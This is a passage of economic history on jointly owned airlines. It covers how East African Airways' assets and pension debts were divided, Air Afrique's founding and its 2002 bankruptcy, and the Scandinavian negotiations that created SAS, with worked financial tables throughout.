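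Most property then stayed where it was, and the states that held more than their share owed compensation to the one that held less. This made sense because harbours and hangars could not be moved, and the new national companies had been using the property for seven years. The main exception was railway rolling stock. A working party counted 6,863 coaches and wagons in Kenya and Uganda, allocated 1,039 of them to Uganda, and agreed how to mark each one.

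The agreement entitled Kenya to 42 per cent of the combined net assets, Tanzania to 32 per cent and Uganda to 26 per cent. The following amounts are in millions of shillings, except in the last row.

| | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets held | 6,207.00 | 4,198.00 | 1,508.00 | 11,913.00 |
| Share due | 42% | 32% | 26% | 100% |
| Amount due | 5,003.46 | 3,812.16 | 3,097.38 | 11,913.00 |
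| Excess or shortfall | +1,203.54 | +385.84 | −1,589.38 | 0 |
| The same in $ million | +144.7 | +46.4 | −191.1 | 0 |

Uganda's share, for example, was 26 per cent of 11,913 million, or 3,097.38 million. Uganda already held 1,508 million, so Kenya and Tanzania owed it the remaining 1,589.38 million, worth $191.1 million.

The percentages were a compromise that, according to the agreement, took account of both the location of the assets and the states' common ownership. Kenya held 52 per cent of the assets, Tanzania 35 per cent and Uganda 13 per cent, while equal ownership would have given each a third. Kenya and Uganda each received a percentage between what they held and a third, but Tanzania's 32 per cent was lower than both. No simple average of location and ownership gives that result, so bargaining or some other consideration must have affected the division.

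An equal split would have cost Kenya about $269 million instead of $145 million. Uganda would have received $296 million, $105 million more than it was due under the agreement. Kenya therefore gained a good deal from having the assets on its territory, even after a mediator had found that it held too many of them.

### How Kenya and Tanzania were to pay

Kenya agreed to pay over eight years, with 7 per cent annual interest on the balance. For the first five years it owed $14.7 million every six months, and the last payment was due in July 1992. Kenya could pay in dollars into the Bank of Uganda's account in New York, but Uganda could choose to take part of the money as Kenyan goods, services or property. The two governments deducted $8.7 million at the start, mostly because Kenya had already paid more than its share of the Community's foreign debts.

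Tanzania paid Uganda by cancelling debts that Uganda owed it, mainly under a loan agreement of December 1979, a few months after the war. About $10 million of the $46.4 million was for Tanzania's overpayments on the Community's debts. Cancelling debts saved Tanzania foreign currency but gave Uganda no money to buy aircraft or locomotives.

### The airline's debts

The governments divided the Community's long-term debts of $344 million in the same 42:32:26 ratio. From July 1984 each state was to be solely responsible for its own part, under separate agreements with the creditors. The creditors agreed to give up any joint and several guarantees, under which one government could have had to pay its neighbours' debts.

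The airline's loans, including those for the VC10s, the DC-9s and a Boeing 707, came to 195.6 million shillings, or $23.5 million. This makes the reported total debt of $120 million look even less likely, because unpaid bills would have had to be about four times as large as the loans. But a total debt of 120 million shillings is too low, since the loans alone came to more than that.

In February 1987 the three presidents signed a correction, because the 1984 list had listed the airline's overseas assets under the railways. Those assets were worth 150.2 million shillings, almost exactly the total of the airline's short-term overseas bills (46.4 million) and its VC10 and Boeing 707 loans (103.8 million). The negotiators therefore seem to have treated the property abroad, presumably including the VC10s, as covering those debts. That left about $11 million of the airline's loans for the three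 governments to share.

Uganda took on 26 per cent of the DC-9 loans, about $2.3 million, although it had no DC-9. This was less unfair than it sounds, because the aircraft should have counted as assets of the states that held them, increasing the compensation due to Uganda.

The airline's other creditors had to rely on the state where they had registered their claims before the end of 1978, under that state's own procedures. Tanzania's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Act* gave most of the agreement the force of law there but, for unclear reasons, left the airline out of its definition of the corporations.

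### Pensions, and a bill forty years later

The agreement required each state to pay pensions to its own nationals who had retired from the corporations, and to protect the pension rights of those still working at the cut-off date. It also made each state responsible for staff whose last post had been on its territory, apart from those covered by a separate agreement with Britain. These rules overlapped, so a Tanzanian engineer who had retired from a post in Nairobi could, on the wording, have claimed from either Tanzania or Kenya. The Crown Agents, a British body that managed funds for overseas governments, held another £21.8 million of pension and provident money. The three central bank governors were to look after it until actuaries worked out how to divide it.

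Uganda had recognised the former employees as state pensioners in a 1978 decree, but it calculated their benefits under its own pension law. That law used a different formula from the agreement's to convert part of a pension into a lump sum. Kenya and Tanzania used the agreement's terms, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Report of the Committee on East African Community Affairs* (2025), and the Ugandans received much less.

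The agreement bound Uganda in its dealings with the other two states from 1984, but Uganda had never passed a law giving it effect at home. Bills from 1990 and 2004 did not become law. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Bill on the East African Community (EAC) pension claims in the offing*, the minister responsible, Rebecca Kadaga, said that Uganda had fully paid 474 former airline employees but that 150 were still waiting. Kadaga introduced a new bill in October 2024. *Parliament passes EAC Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2025), a notice on Parliament's website, reports that it passed on 5 March 2025.

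One MP wanted Uganda's government to add 7 per cent interest to what it still owed the pensioners, the same rate the government had been entitled to on late compensation from its neighbours. The committee declined to put this in the bill because the agreement did not provide for it, and left the ministries to consider the idea.

### What the delay cost

The three governments took more than seven years after the last flight to agree who owned what. Umbricht needed nearly four of those years to find out what property existed and propose a division. An up-to-date asset register and a ratio for dividing the property, agreed in advance, would have saved much of that time. They might not have saved the rest, since governments that had withheld ticket money from the airline while it was operating could also have ignored a clause about dividing its property.

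The delay cost Uganda the most. Its compensation was based on 1977 values, but interest ran only from the signing in 1984. Simple interest at 7 per cent on $191.1 million for the intervening years would have come to about $92 million. Uganda's neighbours gained what it lost, with about $70 million going to Kenya. Kenya had the most property and the least reason to hurry, and the delay in effect gave it an interest-free loan from the former partner in the weakest position.

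## Air Afrique, 1961 to 2002

Unlike the owners of East African Airways, the founders of Air Afrique agreed in advance what would happen when a member left. Under their 1961 treaty, a state could leave on six months' notice, and the remaining states would take over its shares. The airline survived the departures of Cameroon and Gabon in the 1970s and flew until January 2002, when it had run out of aircraft and cash. By then each of its eleven member governments stood to gain much more from the jobs, routes and free seats it could provide than from a small share of its profits.

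### The Yaoundé Treaty

Eleven former French colonies signed the Treaty on Air Transport in Africa at Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, on 28 March 1961. They were Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, Congo (Brazzaville), Dahomey (now Benin), Gabon, Ivory Coast, Mauritania, Niger, Senegal and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). Most had been independent for less than a year. Travel between two of them could be as roundabout as a phone call, which might go through a switchboard in Paris, according to a New York Times report in the Taipei Times (2001).

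The project's main promoter was Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the president of Ivory Coast. *Air Afrique, un rêve panafricain*, an article on the Senegalese news site SenePlus, quotes the memoirs of Gervais Koffi Djondo, who called Houphouët-Boigny the project's travelling salesman and attributed this to Ivory Coast's economic weight in French-speaking Africa. That economic weight later made some other member states resentful.

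The states pooled their traffic rights by each giving Air Afrique an exclusive concession on its international traffic, apart from some rights between neighbours, and kept control of their domestic flights (Goldstein 1999, *Infrastructure Development and Regulatory Reform in Sub-Saharan Africa*). But each government still negotiated its own air agreements. *Transnational Cooperation in Air Transport* (Imam 1966), a McGill University law thesis, reprints the treaty in English. Article 10 required a government to send any draft agreement to a Committee of Ministers, which could only give an opinion. If Senegal wanted to let a foreign charter company fly tourists to Dakar, the other ten ministers could object that this would take passengers from the joint airline, but they could not stop it.

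In an annex to the treaty, each state promised to give the company every authorisation it needed to transfer its funds, a problem that later grounded East African Airways. Most members also used the CFA franc, which France guaranteed at a fixed rate to the French franc, so their governments had little reason to block transfers of ticket money to save foreign exchange.

The founders were less successful with the headquarters. The company's articles gave it an establishment with "the attributes of a head office" in all eleven capitals, and the board could meet in any of them. This avoided an argument in 1961, but in practice the managers worked in Abidjan, then the capital of Ivory Coast. ICAO later published the treaty in a circular for governments, *Treaty on Air Transport in Africa*, to help other states interested in joint airlines.

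### Equal shares

Air Afrique's capital was 500 million CFA francs, about $2 million. Each of the eleven states took 6 per cent, giving them 66 per cent together. The other 34 per cent went to Sodetraf, which Air France and UAT, a private French airline, owned equally. The shareholders paid only a quarter of the money at first. Even the full amount would have bought less than a third of a Boeing 707, so Air Afrique started with aircraft leased from the two French airlines.

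UAT merged with another company in 1963 to form UTA. In the reorganisation that followed, Sodetraf's share fell to 28 per cent and the states' rose to 72 per cent. UTA owned three-quarters of Sodetraf and Air France the rest. Togo became the twelfth member later in the 1960s, and 72 per cent is 6 per cent for each of twelve states, so the French side probably gave up six points to make room for it. But the articles protected the ratio between the states' shares and everyone else's, so the existing members should have made room for Togo out of their own 66 per cent.

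| Date | Member states | States' total | Others' total | Equal share per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 11 | 66% | 34% | 6.00% |
| With Togo | 12 | 72% | 28% | 6.00% |
| After Cameroon left | 11 | 72% | 28% | 6.55% |
| 1985 | 10 | 72% | 28% | 7.20% |
| 1999 | 11 | 70.4% | 29.6% | 6.40% |
| 2001 | 11 | 68.4% | 31.6% | 6.22% |

A different figure, 6.18 per cent per state, appears in accounts of the years after Cameroon left. It can't be right if Sodetraf had 28 per cent and there were no other shareholders, because the total would be only 95.98 per cent. The eleven remaining states may have taken up just a third of Cameroon's 6 per cent, which would have raised each state's share from 6 to 6.18 per cent and left 4 per cent unassigned. But this is a guess, and the treaty required them to share out all of Cameroon's stake.

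Equal shareholding made it easier for small states to join, but it made the airline's capital depend on what its poorest members could contribute. If Air Afrique needed 11 billion CFA francs from eleven states, Chad had to contribute 1 billion, the same as Ivory Coast. The richer members could not buy Chad's part of the new shares without breaking the rule of equal participation.

The board was also very large. The articles gave shareholders seats in proportion to their shares, with at least two for each state. The eleven states therefore needed at least 22 seats. They held about 70 per cent of the shares in the late 1990s, so a proportional board had to have about 31 members. Goldstein counted 32 in 1999 and noted that General Motors, then the largest American company, had 15.

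### Cameroon and Gabon leave

Cameroon's president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, wanted the headquarters in Douala, which had more traffic than any other African city the airline served. He also complained that too few Cameroonians held senior management posts. Saraba's *Impossible n’est pas Camerounais*, an essay by a Douala airport employee, calls the dispute a contest of egos between Ahidjo and Houphouët-Boigny. Saraba relies partly on old colleagues' memories and is openly fond of Ahidjo's airline. But Ahidjo's complaint made commercial sense, because Cameroon's share was no larger than the other states' despite Douala's traffic, while the head office's wages and contracts went to Abidjan.

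Ahidjo founded Cameroon Airlines in July 1971 and withdrew the country from Air Afrique in September. The new airline's first flight, on 1 November, went from Douala to Yaoundé with a French captain and a Cameroonian co-pilot. Ahidjo could leave because he had a busy airport and a willing foreign partner. Goldstein reports that Air France invested in the national airlines of both Cameroon and Gabon. Air France already owned a quarter of Sodetraf, and so had a stake in the airline it was helping members to leave.

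Gabon left in 1976, or in 1977 by some accounts. The treaty required six months' notice, so Gabon may have given notice in 1976 and ceased to be a member in 1977. Its exit is a little surprising because it had gained from Cameroon's departure, which led Air Afrique to move its regional headquarters for Central Africa from Douala to Libreville, Gabon's capital, in 1971. Hosting the headquarters was not enough to keep Gabon in, since it could pay for its own airline.

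The New York Times report describes Gabon and Cameroon, the two countries that left, as richer members and oil producers. Oil wealth could explain why Gabon left, just after oil prices rose in 1973 and 1974, but not why Cameroon did, since Cameroon began producing oil only in the late 1970s.

Two poorer members threatened to leave but stayed. In August 1971 President Jean-Bedel Bokassa of the Central African Republic announced that his country would form its own airline, Air Centrafrique, but he shelved the plan. President François Tombalbaye of Chad, angry that the regional headquarters had gone to Libreville, threatened to withdraw in 1972. Neither man seems to have explained publicly why he changed his mind. The most likely reason is that they had no good alternative. Both countries were landlocked and had so little traffic that they could hardly have filled a long-haul aircraft of their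 own. Threatening to leave was still worthwhile if it won them a route or a few jobs.

Air Afrique survived these departures because no member was as essential to it as Kenya had been to East African Airways. Cameroon was important, but eleven other states still used the airline after Cameroon left. The exit rule also helped by letting the remaining members take over a departing member's shares without first agreeing on what every workshop and aircraft was worth.

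### The debts of the 1980s

Air Afrique made money in its early years. In 1964 it earned a profit of $989,000 on revenue of about $42 million. Imam thought its future was promising. At the time, French expatriates did most of the skilled work and held all the supervisory posts.

Twenty years later the airline was close to insolvency. African Aviation's *Air Afrique struggles to control costs* (1985) gives its debts in February 1985 as more than $250 million. Much of this came from modernising the fleet, which had recently gained three Airbus A300s and a Boeing 747 freighter. About $50 million, a fifth of the total, corresponded to contributions that the ten member states had not paid. The arrears were not the airline's main problem, since full payment would still have left it with about $200 million of debt, but it had to borrow to replace the missing contributions and pay interest on the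 loans.

The director-general, Aoussou Koffi, also blamed the cost of fuel, which had risen from $35 million in 1978 to $62.8 million in 1984, as well as overstaffing, foreign competition and the weak economies of the member states. In 1983 the president of the airline's council warned that uncontrolled charter flights, particularly to Abidjan and Dakar, threatened the airline's survival. Both cities were in member states, whose governments could have refused the charters permission to land. Goldstein describes letting them land as free riding. A government that admitted charters got more tourists for itself, while all the members shared the airline's losses.

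In September 1984 staff stopped work for 72 hours over Koffi's plan to cut costs by reducing jobs and pay. The dispute continued until the airline dismissed 116 pilots and technicians, 56 of them French, and leased foreign aircraft to keep flying. The dismissed French crew asked France's prime minister, Laurent Fabius, to intervene. The strike reportedly cost the airline $1 million a day in leasing fees and lost business, but its operating loss for the whole year was less than $10 million, so the losses cannot have continued at that rate for long.

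### Staff and output

In 1985 Air Afrique had about 5,600 employees and carried 757,000 passengers, or 135 per employee. Passenger numbers hardly changed over the next decade, with 754,000 in 1989 and 761,000 in 1995. Staff numbers fell to a little over 4,200 by 1994, so the number of passengers per employee rose by about a third, to around 180.

Employees per aircraft is a rougher measure, because a DC-10 needs more crew and ground staff than a DC-4. It still shows when the airline's staffing was most out of proportion to its fleet.

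| Year | Employees | Aircraft | Employees per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2,500 | 9 | 278 |
| 1970 | 3,370 | 11 | 306 |
| 1975 | 3,726 | 10 | 373 |
| 1985–86 | 5,600 | 10 | 560 |
| 1994 | 4,200 | 12 | 350 |
| 2001 | 4,600 | 6 | 767 |

Critics often quoted the last figure, or a similar one based on 4,200 employees, but it was so high mainly because the airline had lost aircraft. It had 15 in 1998, and 4,200 employees would have been 280 per aircraft, almost the same as in 1965. Air Afrique also did its own ground handling, catering and ticket sales, because many of its cities had no contractors to do them. An airline that bought these services would not have had those jobs on its payroll. Even so, the workforce was probably too big. In 1998, Air Afrique's chief executive thought it needed to shrink by about 20 per cent.

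### Why the members resisted cuts

Ten states held 72 per cent of the airline in equal shares, so each had 7.2 per cent. Suppose the airline closed an unprofitable route to one of them and saved $1 million a year. That state's share of the saving would be $72,000, but its citizens would bear almost the whole loss of the service. Its government would therefore oppose the cut even if the route was worth only a tenth of what it cost. The other members would support the cut, but each would oppose a similar cut to one of its own routes.

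Burkina Faso's response was largely consistent with this. Fadugba (1985), in *Prospects for a West African airline*, reports that in 1984 Air Afrique stopped flying to a city in Burkina Faso under a plan to close unprofitable routes. The government announced that it would review its membership. Officials wanted to stay, but objected to paying "unfairly" for the airline's financial problems. Their complaint was reasonable, because governments had asked Air Afrique to fly unprofitable routes as a public service and, Goldstein found, had not adequately compensated it.

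The airline filled jobs in the same way. Sir Harry Tirvengadum, who ran it in 1997 and 1998, told the magazine Jeune Afrique that it had many competent staff but also many incompetent ones, because it had tended to recruit to represent member states at the expense of efficiency. A manager who wanted to dismiss 400 people therefore had to consider how many came from each country. Dismissing an equal number from each, whatever their posts, would have looked fair but left the airline with too few people in some skills and too many in others.

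The governments' most expensive demand was that each have a direct flight to Europe. Goldstein thought hubs at Abidjan and possibly Dakar would have been much more profitable. Air Afrique compromised by sending large aircraft from Paris to several capitals in turn. One route in 1973 went from Paris to Marseille, Niamey, Cotonou and Abidjan. Each stop added fuel costs and landing fees, and passengers for Abidjan had to sit through all of them. Air Afrique began non-stop flights from Paris to Abidjan and Dakar only in June 1999, long after European competitors had started flying non-stop to the main cities.

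The governments had a real argument against a hub at Abidjan. A traveller from Niamey to Paris would have had to fly south first and change planes, and the regional network was already thin. Fadugba cites a study of the sixteen countries in the Economic Community of West African States, which found that only 10 of the 120 possible routes between their capitals carried more than 20,000 passengers a year. The Nigerien government also had no guarantee that the connecting flight would be kept in the next round of cuts.

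Free travel was the simplest abuse. The New York Times report mentions seats given to governments that never paid, and business-class seats for ministers' girlfriends. Bah Amadou, a retired technician, recalled that anyone with an Air Afrique name tag could also send large amounts of cargo free, which left customers unable to get a few extra kilograms on board. A government that took $1 million of seats without paying bore only about $72,000 of the loss as a shareholder.

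### A French chief executive, 1989 to 1996

Auxence Ickonga, who had run Congo's state oil company, took over from Koffi in 1985 with a plan to cut 515 jobs. He sold a Boeing 747 for $60 million, and the airline made a small profit that year, but it lost 288 million French francs in 1988. The member states then asked France for help. In March 1989 they appointed Yves Roland-Billecart as the airline's first non-African chief executive. He had headed the French state's overseas development fund but had never worked for an airline.

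His first results were good. He cut about 1,600 jobs in June 1989, which no African chief executive had managed, and the airline made a profit of 7.3 million francs that year. An outsider with French financial backing may have found it easier to resist requests from eleven governments.

He then ordered four Airbus A310s, which arrived between 1991 and 1993. He argued that Airbus was offering very good terms because other buyers, including Air France, had withdrawn. The airline had very little cash, so it borrowed the money from Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank. Goldstein points out that the loans ran for only 12 years, when 20 was usual for an aircraft. For every $100 million borrowed, the airline had to repay an average of $8.3 million of principal a year instead of $5 million. The aircraft were also too large for most African routes, where short-haul propeller aircraft would have been cheaper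 to run.

This was a dangerous purchase for an airline in that condition, whatever discount Airbus gave. Goldstein attributes it partly to weak control by the owners. The board had 32 people, mostly appointed to look after their own countries, and was poorly placed to question the financing of an aircraft that every member would welcome at their country's airport.

### The devaluation of 1994

In January 1994 the CFA franc lost half its value, falling from 50 to 100 per French franc. Air Afrique had borrowed largely in foreign currencies, and those loans doubled in CFA francs. Some of its income doubled too, because passengers who bought tickets in France paid in French francs.

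France accounted for about 40 per cent of Air Afrique's market, according to Goldstein. The other figures in this example are invented. They are in billions of CFA francs and are based on fares staying the same in each country's currency.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 50 | 100 |
| Yearly sales in France | 20 | 40 |
| Yearly sales in Africa | 30 | 30 |
| Debt as a share of sales | 100% | 143% |

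The debt burden in this example rises by 43 per cent, which is bad but much less than double. But the airline also had to pay more CFA francs for fuel and spare parts, and fuel was 18 to 20 per cent of its costs, compared with an industry average of 12 per cent. It could raise its fares in Africa only so far, since its customers there had just become poorer. The devaluation also hurt nearly all its government owners at the same time, so none of them was well placed to cover for the others.

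In 1995 Air Afrique closed several European routes, including those to London and Geneva. It still lost $35 million in 1996 on revenue of $398 million. That September the board refused for the first time to approve the annual report, and Roland-Billecart resigned. He blamed the governments' interference for the failure of his restructuring, while employees blamed the Airbuses.

### Seized aircraft and unpaid capital calls

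Tirvengadum, who had run Air Mauritius, tightened cost controls and stopped hiring. In July 1998 creditors seized the four A310s because Air Afrique had fallen behind on its payments. Goldstein notes that the seizure helped in one way, since the airline no longer had to pay for the planes. But the airline then leased two Airbus A330s to replace some of the lost capacity, as Flight International reported in June 2001, so part of the saving disappeared.

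Under one plan to improve the fleet's finances, a new company would buy the aircraft and lease them back to the airline. Its shareholders would be the eleven governments and ASECNA, the agency that runs air traffic control in much of French-speaking Africa. ASECNA deposited its share, 64.5 per cent of the money, but only five of the eleven governments deposited theirs. Only Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal paid their parts of a separate request for 20 billion CFA francs of new capital.

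As with the East African corporations, each government had reason to ignore a capital call if it doubted that the others would pay. Tirvengadum resigned in January 1999, officially because of his health, though insiders blamed a lack of shareholder support.

Service became so poor that passengers called the airline "Air Maybe". Flights arrived half a day late or left several hours early, and agents overbooked them so heavily that people without money for a bribe could wait for days. Jeune Afrique reported that the next chief executive, Pape Sow Thiam, always flew to Paris on Air France.

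### The failed rescue of 2001

Late in 2000 the member states turned to the World Bank, which provided $800,000 for restructuring and endorsed the appointment of Jeffrey Erickson, a former head of the American airline TWA. When Erickson arrived in January 2001, Air Afrique's debt had grown by $40 million in sixty days, and he said he did not know how this had happened.

Erickson wanted to halve the staff of 4,200, which caused great anger in Abidjan. By his own rule, an airline needs 100 to 200 employees per aircraft, so a fleet of six would have justified 1,200 at most. The cut was quite mild by that standard, since it would have left 350 employees per aircraft, or 210 if he had acquired the four extra planes he hoped for.

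In April the World Bank gave the governments two options. They could liquidate the airline without a successor, or they could create a new regional company by either restructuring or liquidating the old one. Officials from the member states, including four presidents, met in Abidjan on 13 June. They decided to ask France for help and did not mention the Bank's two options.

In August, Air France agreed to a plan for a new company, Nouvelle Air Afrique. It would hold 35 per cent, up from 11.84 per cent of the old airline, while the states' share would fall from 68 per cent to 22 per cent. These figures come from Mackenzie, who covered the bankruptcy for Flight International, but African Aviation's *Air Afrique goes bankrupt* (2002) puts the states' planned share at 20 per cent. Air France would provide up to €19 million, about half the sum needed to buy the old airline's assets, and its chief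 executive said the new company could take on half the staff.

The two sides could not agree on jobs or traffic rights. African Aviation reports that Air France wanted exclusive rights on the main intercontinental and African routes for ten years. The traffic rights were the most valuable thing a buyer could get, because Air Afrique had almost no aircraft of its own left and a damaged reputation. But the rights belonged to the states, which wanted to open their markets. Newer airlines, such as Air Senegal International, a joint venture with Royal Air Maroc, were already replacing some of Air Afrique's flights. A government that promised Air France ten years of exclusivity would have had to restrict these airlines for the sake of a company in which it owned about 2 per cent.

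Air France also had little reason to compromise. If Air Afrique closed, many of its passengers to Europe would probably switch to Air France, which did take over most of the routes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also reduced air travel and made airlines more careful with cash.

Air Afrique's pilots went on strike for ten days in October over unpaid salaries. VOA's *Air Afrique Resumes Some Flights, but Still Faces Challenges* (2001) reports that cabin crew, who had gone three months without pay, stayed on strike after the pilots returned. An American leasing company took back its Boeing 737 and Airbus A330 aircraft. In January the airline returned its last plane, a leased A300, because it could not be sure of making the monthly payments. All eleven states, Air France and the French development agency agreed to the bankruptcy, which took effect on 7 February 2002, when the airline still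 had more than 4,000 employees.

Air Afrique owed about $445 million. According to the New York Times report, the debt had been about $240 million the previous June, but another estimate from that month was $431 million. The higher estimate fits the final figure much better. The lower one may have left out bills that nobody had yet counted, since even the chief executive could not explain where $40 million had come from.

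### What brought the airline down

Amankwah-Amoah and Debrah (2013), in *Air Afrique*, divide the airline's history into five phases: the golden age, Africanisation, escalating indecision, escalating commitment and dissolution. Escalating commitment is organisational researchers' term for putting more money into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. The rescue of 1989 and the order for new Airbuses seem to fit it well. They also mean the scheme to test two views of why organisations fail, one stressing outside conditions and the other the decisions of managers and owners, and Air Afrique had many problems of both kinds.

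Africanisation is the least supported explanation for the airline's decline. The New York Times report dates the decline from the early 1980s, when Africans came to hold all the top posts. Karim Nana, a mechanic who lived through the change, said that the airline "lacked the means to train properly the people who took over". He is a credible witness to what happened in the workshops, and poor training can explain bad service, but it doesn't explain $250 million of debt. In the early 1980s the airline was also buying aircraft and paying much more for fuel, and its owners were not paying what they owed. The French had not all left either, since nearly half of the pilots and technicians dismissed in 1984 were French nationals. A French chief executive later made the most damaging purchase.

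French competition harmed Air Afrique. UTA was a shareholder and gave technical help, but it also competed for the same passengers on the profitable routes to Europe. It owned three-quarters of Sodetraf, which held 28 per cent of Air Afrique, so its indirect stake was 21 per cent. If UTA took $1 million of profit from Air Afrique, it gained the full amount and lost only $210,000 through that stake. Air France took control of UTA in 1990 and inherited this conflict of interest. Goldstein found that Air France became more aggressive in West Africa as competition grew at home. By the late 1990s Air Afrique's share of traffic on its European routes had fallen from 32 to 26 per cent, and it filled about 65 per cent of its capacity, compared with 75 per cent on Air France's African network.

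Some employees went further. Nana called the airline's troubles "a well-planned death by the West". This is hard to believe, because the French state and French companies kept putting money and managers into Air Afrique for four decades, and they lost some of that money when it failed. French interests were also divided, since the government wanted influence in its former colonies, Airbus wanted orders, and Air France wanted passengers. Air Afrique depended on all three and could expect advice that served one or another of them.

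The A310 loans and the devaluation best explain the timing of the collapse. The airline might have survived either one alone, but together they left it with short-term loans in foreign currencies and a local currency worth half as much. Creditors took the aircraft four years later. But the airline had been close to insolvency in 1985, before either happened, so something else must have made it weak.

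The most likely explanation for Air Afrique's collapse is the way its owners behaved. The auditors Price Waterhouse concluded in the early 1980s that the airline could be viable with tighter financial control, a new management structure and less political interference. Erickson made much the same diagnosis in 2001, saying it had been "a political entity" for forty years. Outside consultants tend to blame politicians, since they work for them only briefly, but the unpaid contributions, route disputes and hiring by nationality all support this diagnosis.

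Airlines owned by one government, rather than eleven, also suffered from political interference. Cameroon Airlines ended up with the same faults as Air Afrique. The Saraba essay describes overstaffing, growing debts, and officials who travelled with their families without paying in the 1990s. The airline closed in 2008. Nigeria Airways and Ghana Airways, which also had single owners, failed too.

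Joint ownership mattered more in repairing the damage. Kenya Airways was in a desperate condition in the early 1990s after years of political interference. The Kenyan government replaced its board in 1993, took over its old debts and sold 26 per cent of it to the Dutch airline KLM in January 1996. By 1998 profits were rising quickly. Air Afrique's owners considered most of the same measures. But Kenya Airways needed only one government to take on its debts, while Air Afrique needed money from eleven and never got all of them to pay.

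## The SAS consortium, 1946 to 2001

In December 1960 ministers from Sweden, Denmark and Norway met in Stockholm because SAS needed new capital. By the following July its owners had paid in 210 million Swedish kronor, each contributing its agreed share. Air Afrique's owners never managed to do the same. The Scandinavian owners were richer, but they had also spent the years from 1946 to 1951 working out how to share an airline, a period in which Norway nearly withdrew.

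### From the Atlantic to Europe

Sweden was the strongest partner in 1946 because it had stayed out of the war. When the war ended, the Norwegian airline, Det Norske Luftfartselskap (DNL), had no aircraft or staff, and the Danish one, Det Danske Luftfartselskab (DDL), had a single airworthy plane. Sweden had two airlines. The state owned nearly all of Aerotransport (ABA), which flew mainly in Europe. Svensk Interkontinental Lufttrafik (SILA), a private company led by the Wallenberg banking family, had been flying to New York since June 1945.

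American officials urged the three countries to bid for traffic rights together, but the airlines disagreed about the shares. The Danes suggested 40 per cent for Sweden and 30 per cent each for Denmark and Norway, while the Norwegians wanted three equal shares. The Swedish government wanted at least half, because Sweden had half the population and the only organisation able to run long-haul flights. The talks broke down on 25 June 1946, and the Danes and Norwegians said they would set up their own consortium. SILA then sided with them against its own government. It threatened that unless ABA gave way, it would wind itself up, which would have taken all private capital out of Swedish aviation.

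The leaders of the three delegations agreed on terms in Oslo on the night of 31 July. Sweden received three-sevenths, or 42.9 per cent, and Denmark and Norway two-sevenths each. Sweden gave up its demand for half but received slightly more than the Danes had first suggested. Each partner had the same number of board seats, and the head office went to Stockholm. The agreement was for five years and covered only intercontinental traffic, according to Kungl. Maj:t (1948), a Swedish government bill.

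The three airlines kept competing in Europe, and all lost money in 1947. In April 1948 they formed a revenue pool for their European flights, also under the SAS name. They divided the revenue by tonne-kilometres, a measure of how much each airline carried and how far.

This arrangement suited airlines with low costs, because each airline still paid most of its own expenses. If the pool paid 2 kronor per tonne-kilometre, an airline that spent 1.90 made a small profit and one that spent 2.20 lost money. DNL had the thinnest margins of the three. It also saved the least by joining, because it had competed with the other two on few of its routes.

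### Norway gives notice

In 1948 DDL lost 11.8 million Danish kroner and DNL 17 million Norwegian kroner, partly because of a long mechanics' strike at Bromma, Stockholm's airport. By the end of 1949 DNL had an accumulated deficit of 34.4 million kroner, more than its share capital of 25.25 million. Norwegians also complained that skilled staff were moving to the joint offices in Copenhagen and Stockholm while Norway gained no expertise of its own. In September 1949 the Norwegian transport ministry announced that DNL would have to leave the European pool by 1 April 1950.

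This was the most serious threat to leave that SAS faced before 2001, and no parent company seems to have given formal notice after it. But the threat applied only to the European pool. The Atlantic agreement still had more than a year to run and made a tiny profit in 1949.

Losses were one reason for the merger that followed. Kungl. Maj:t (1950), the bill that put the merger to the Swedish parliament, shows that the SAS board appointed a committee in the middle of 1949 because of them, with one member from each country. The committee found that the three airlines and their two joint organisations had five separate managements, and that a full merger would save about 12.5 million Swedish kronor a year on costs of 132 million. All three airline boards accepted the idea in principle on 9 January 1950, almost three months before the Norwegian deadline. Norway's notice probably made the Danes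 and Swedes take its complaints more seriously, but they also needed the savings.

Each side had to give something up. Norway gave up the option of running its own airline, though DNL could hardly have survived without state money. Denmark had wanted the head office but let Stockholm keep it. Sweden had to sell aircraft to its partners so that the fleet matched the ownership shares. The merged airline was to have fourteen DC-6s, of which eight were Swedish, three Danish and three Norwegian. Denmark and Norway each bought one from Sweden, making the split six, four and four. DDL was to pay ABA about 8.2 million Swedish kronor for all the transferred equipment, and DNL was to pay ABA about 12.7 million.

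The Danish and Norwegian governments also increased their stakes in their national airlines from less than a fifth to half. Norway converted 9 million kroner of state loans to DNL into shares and wrote off another 16 million. The Swedish parliament approved the merger unanimously, and the lower house of the Danish parliament approved it by 77 votes to 14. The Norwegian parliament debated it for ten hours before passing it by 107 to 26, and some supporters were sceptical. The three companies signed the new agreement on 8 February 1951 and backdated it to 1 October 1950, according to Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet, the Swedish ministry now responsible for aviation.

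### The 3:2:2 formula

After the merger, ABA, DDL and DNL stopped flying aircraft and became parent companies that together owned SAS. Each was owned half by its state and half by private shareholders. Sweden had already adopted this model when it merged ABA with SILA in 1948.

The parents shared every profit and loss in the ratio 3:2:2. The following table shows how 70 million kronor would be divided, assuming that each parent raises its part of a capital call by selling equal amounts of new shares to its two groups of owners.

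| Million kronor | Sweden | Denmark | Norway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1 |
| Profit received | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Capital call paid | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Paid by the state | 15 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Paid by private owners | 15 | 10 | 10 | 35 |

The formula applied only among the partners. Outsiders could hold any parent liable for all of SAS's debts. A fuel company owed 7 million kronor could have demanded all of it from the Norwegian parent, which would then have had to recover 3 million from the Swedish parent and 2 million from the Danish one. This was good for SAS's credit, but gave each partner a reason to worry about the others' finances.

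The capital call of 1961 was three times as large as the one in the table. Kungl. Maj:t (1961) asked the Swedish parliament to support a plan in which Denmark and Norway would each pay 60 million kronor and Sweden 90 million. ABA was to raise 67.5 million of Sweden's share by selling stock, half to the state and half to private investors, and to borrow the other 22.5 million from the state. Although the state and private investors owned equal parts of ABA, the state therefore provided 56.25 million and private investors 33.75 million.

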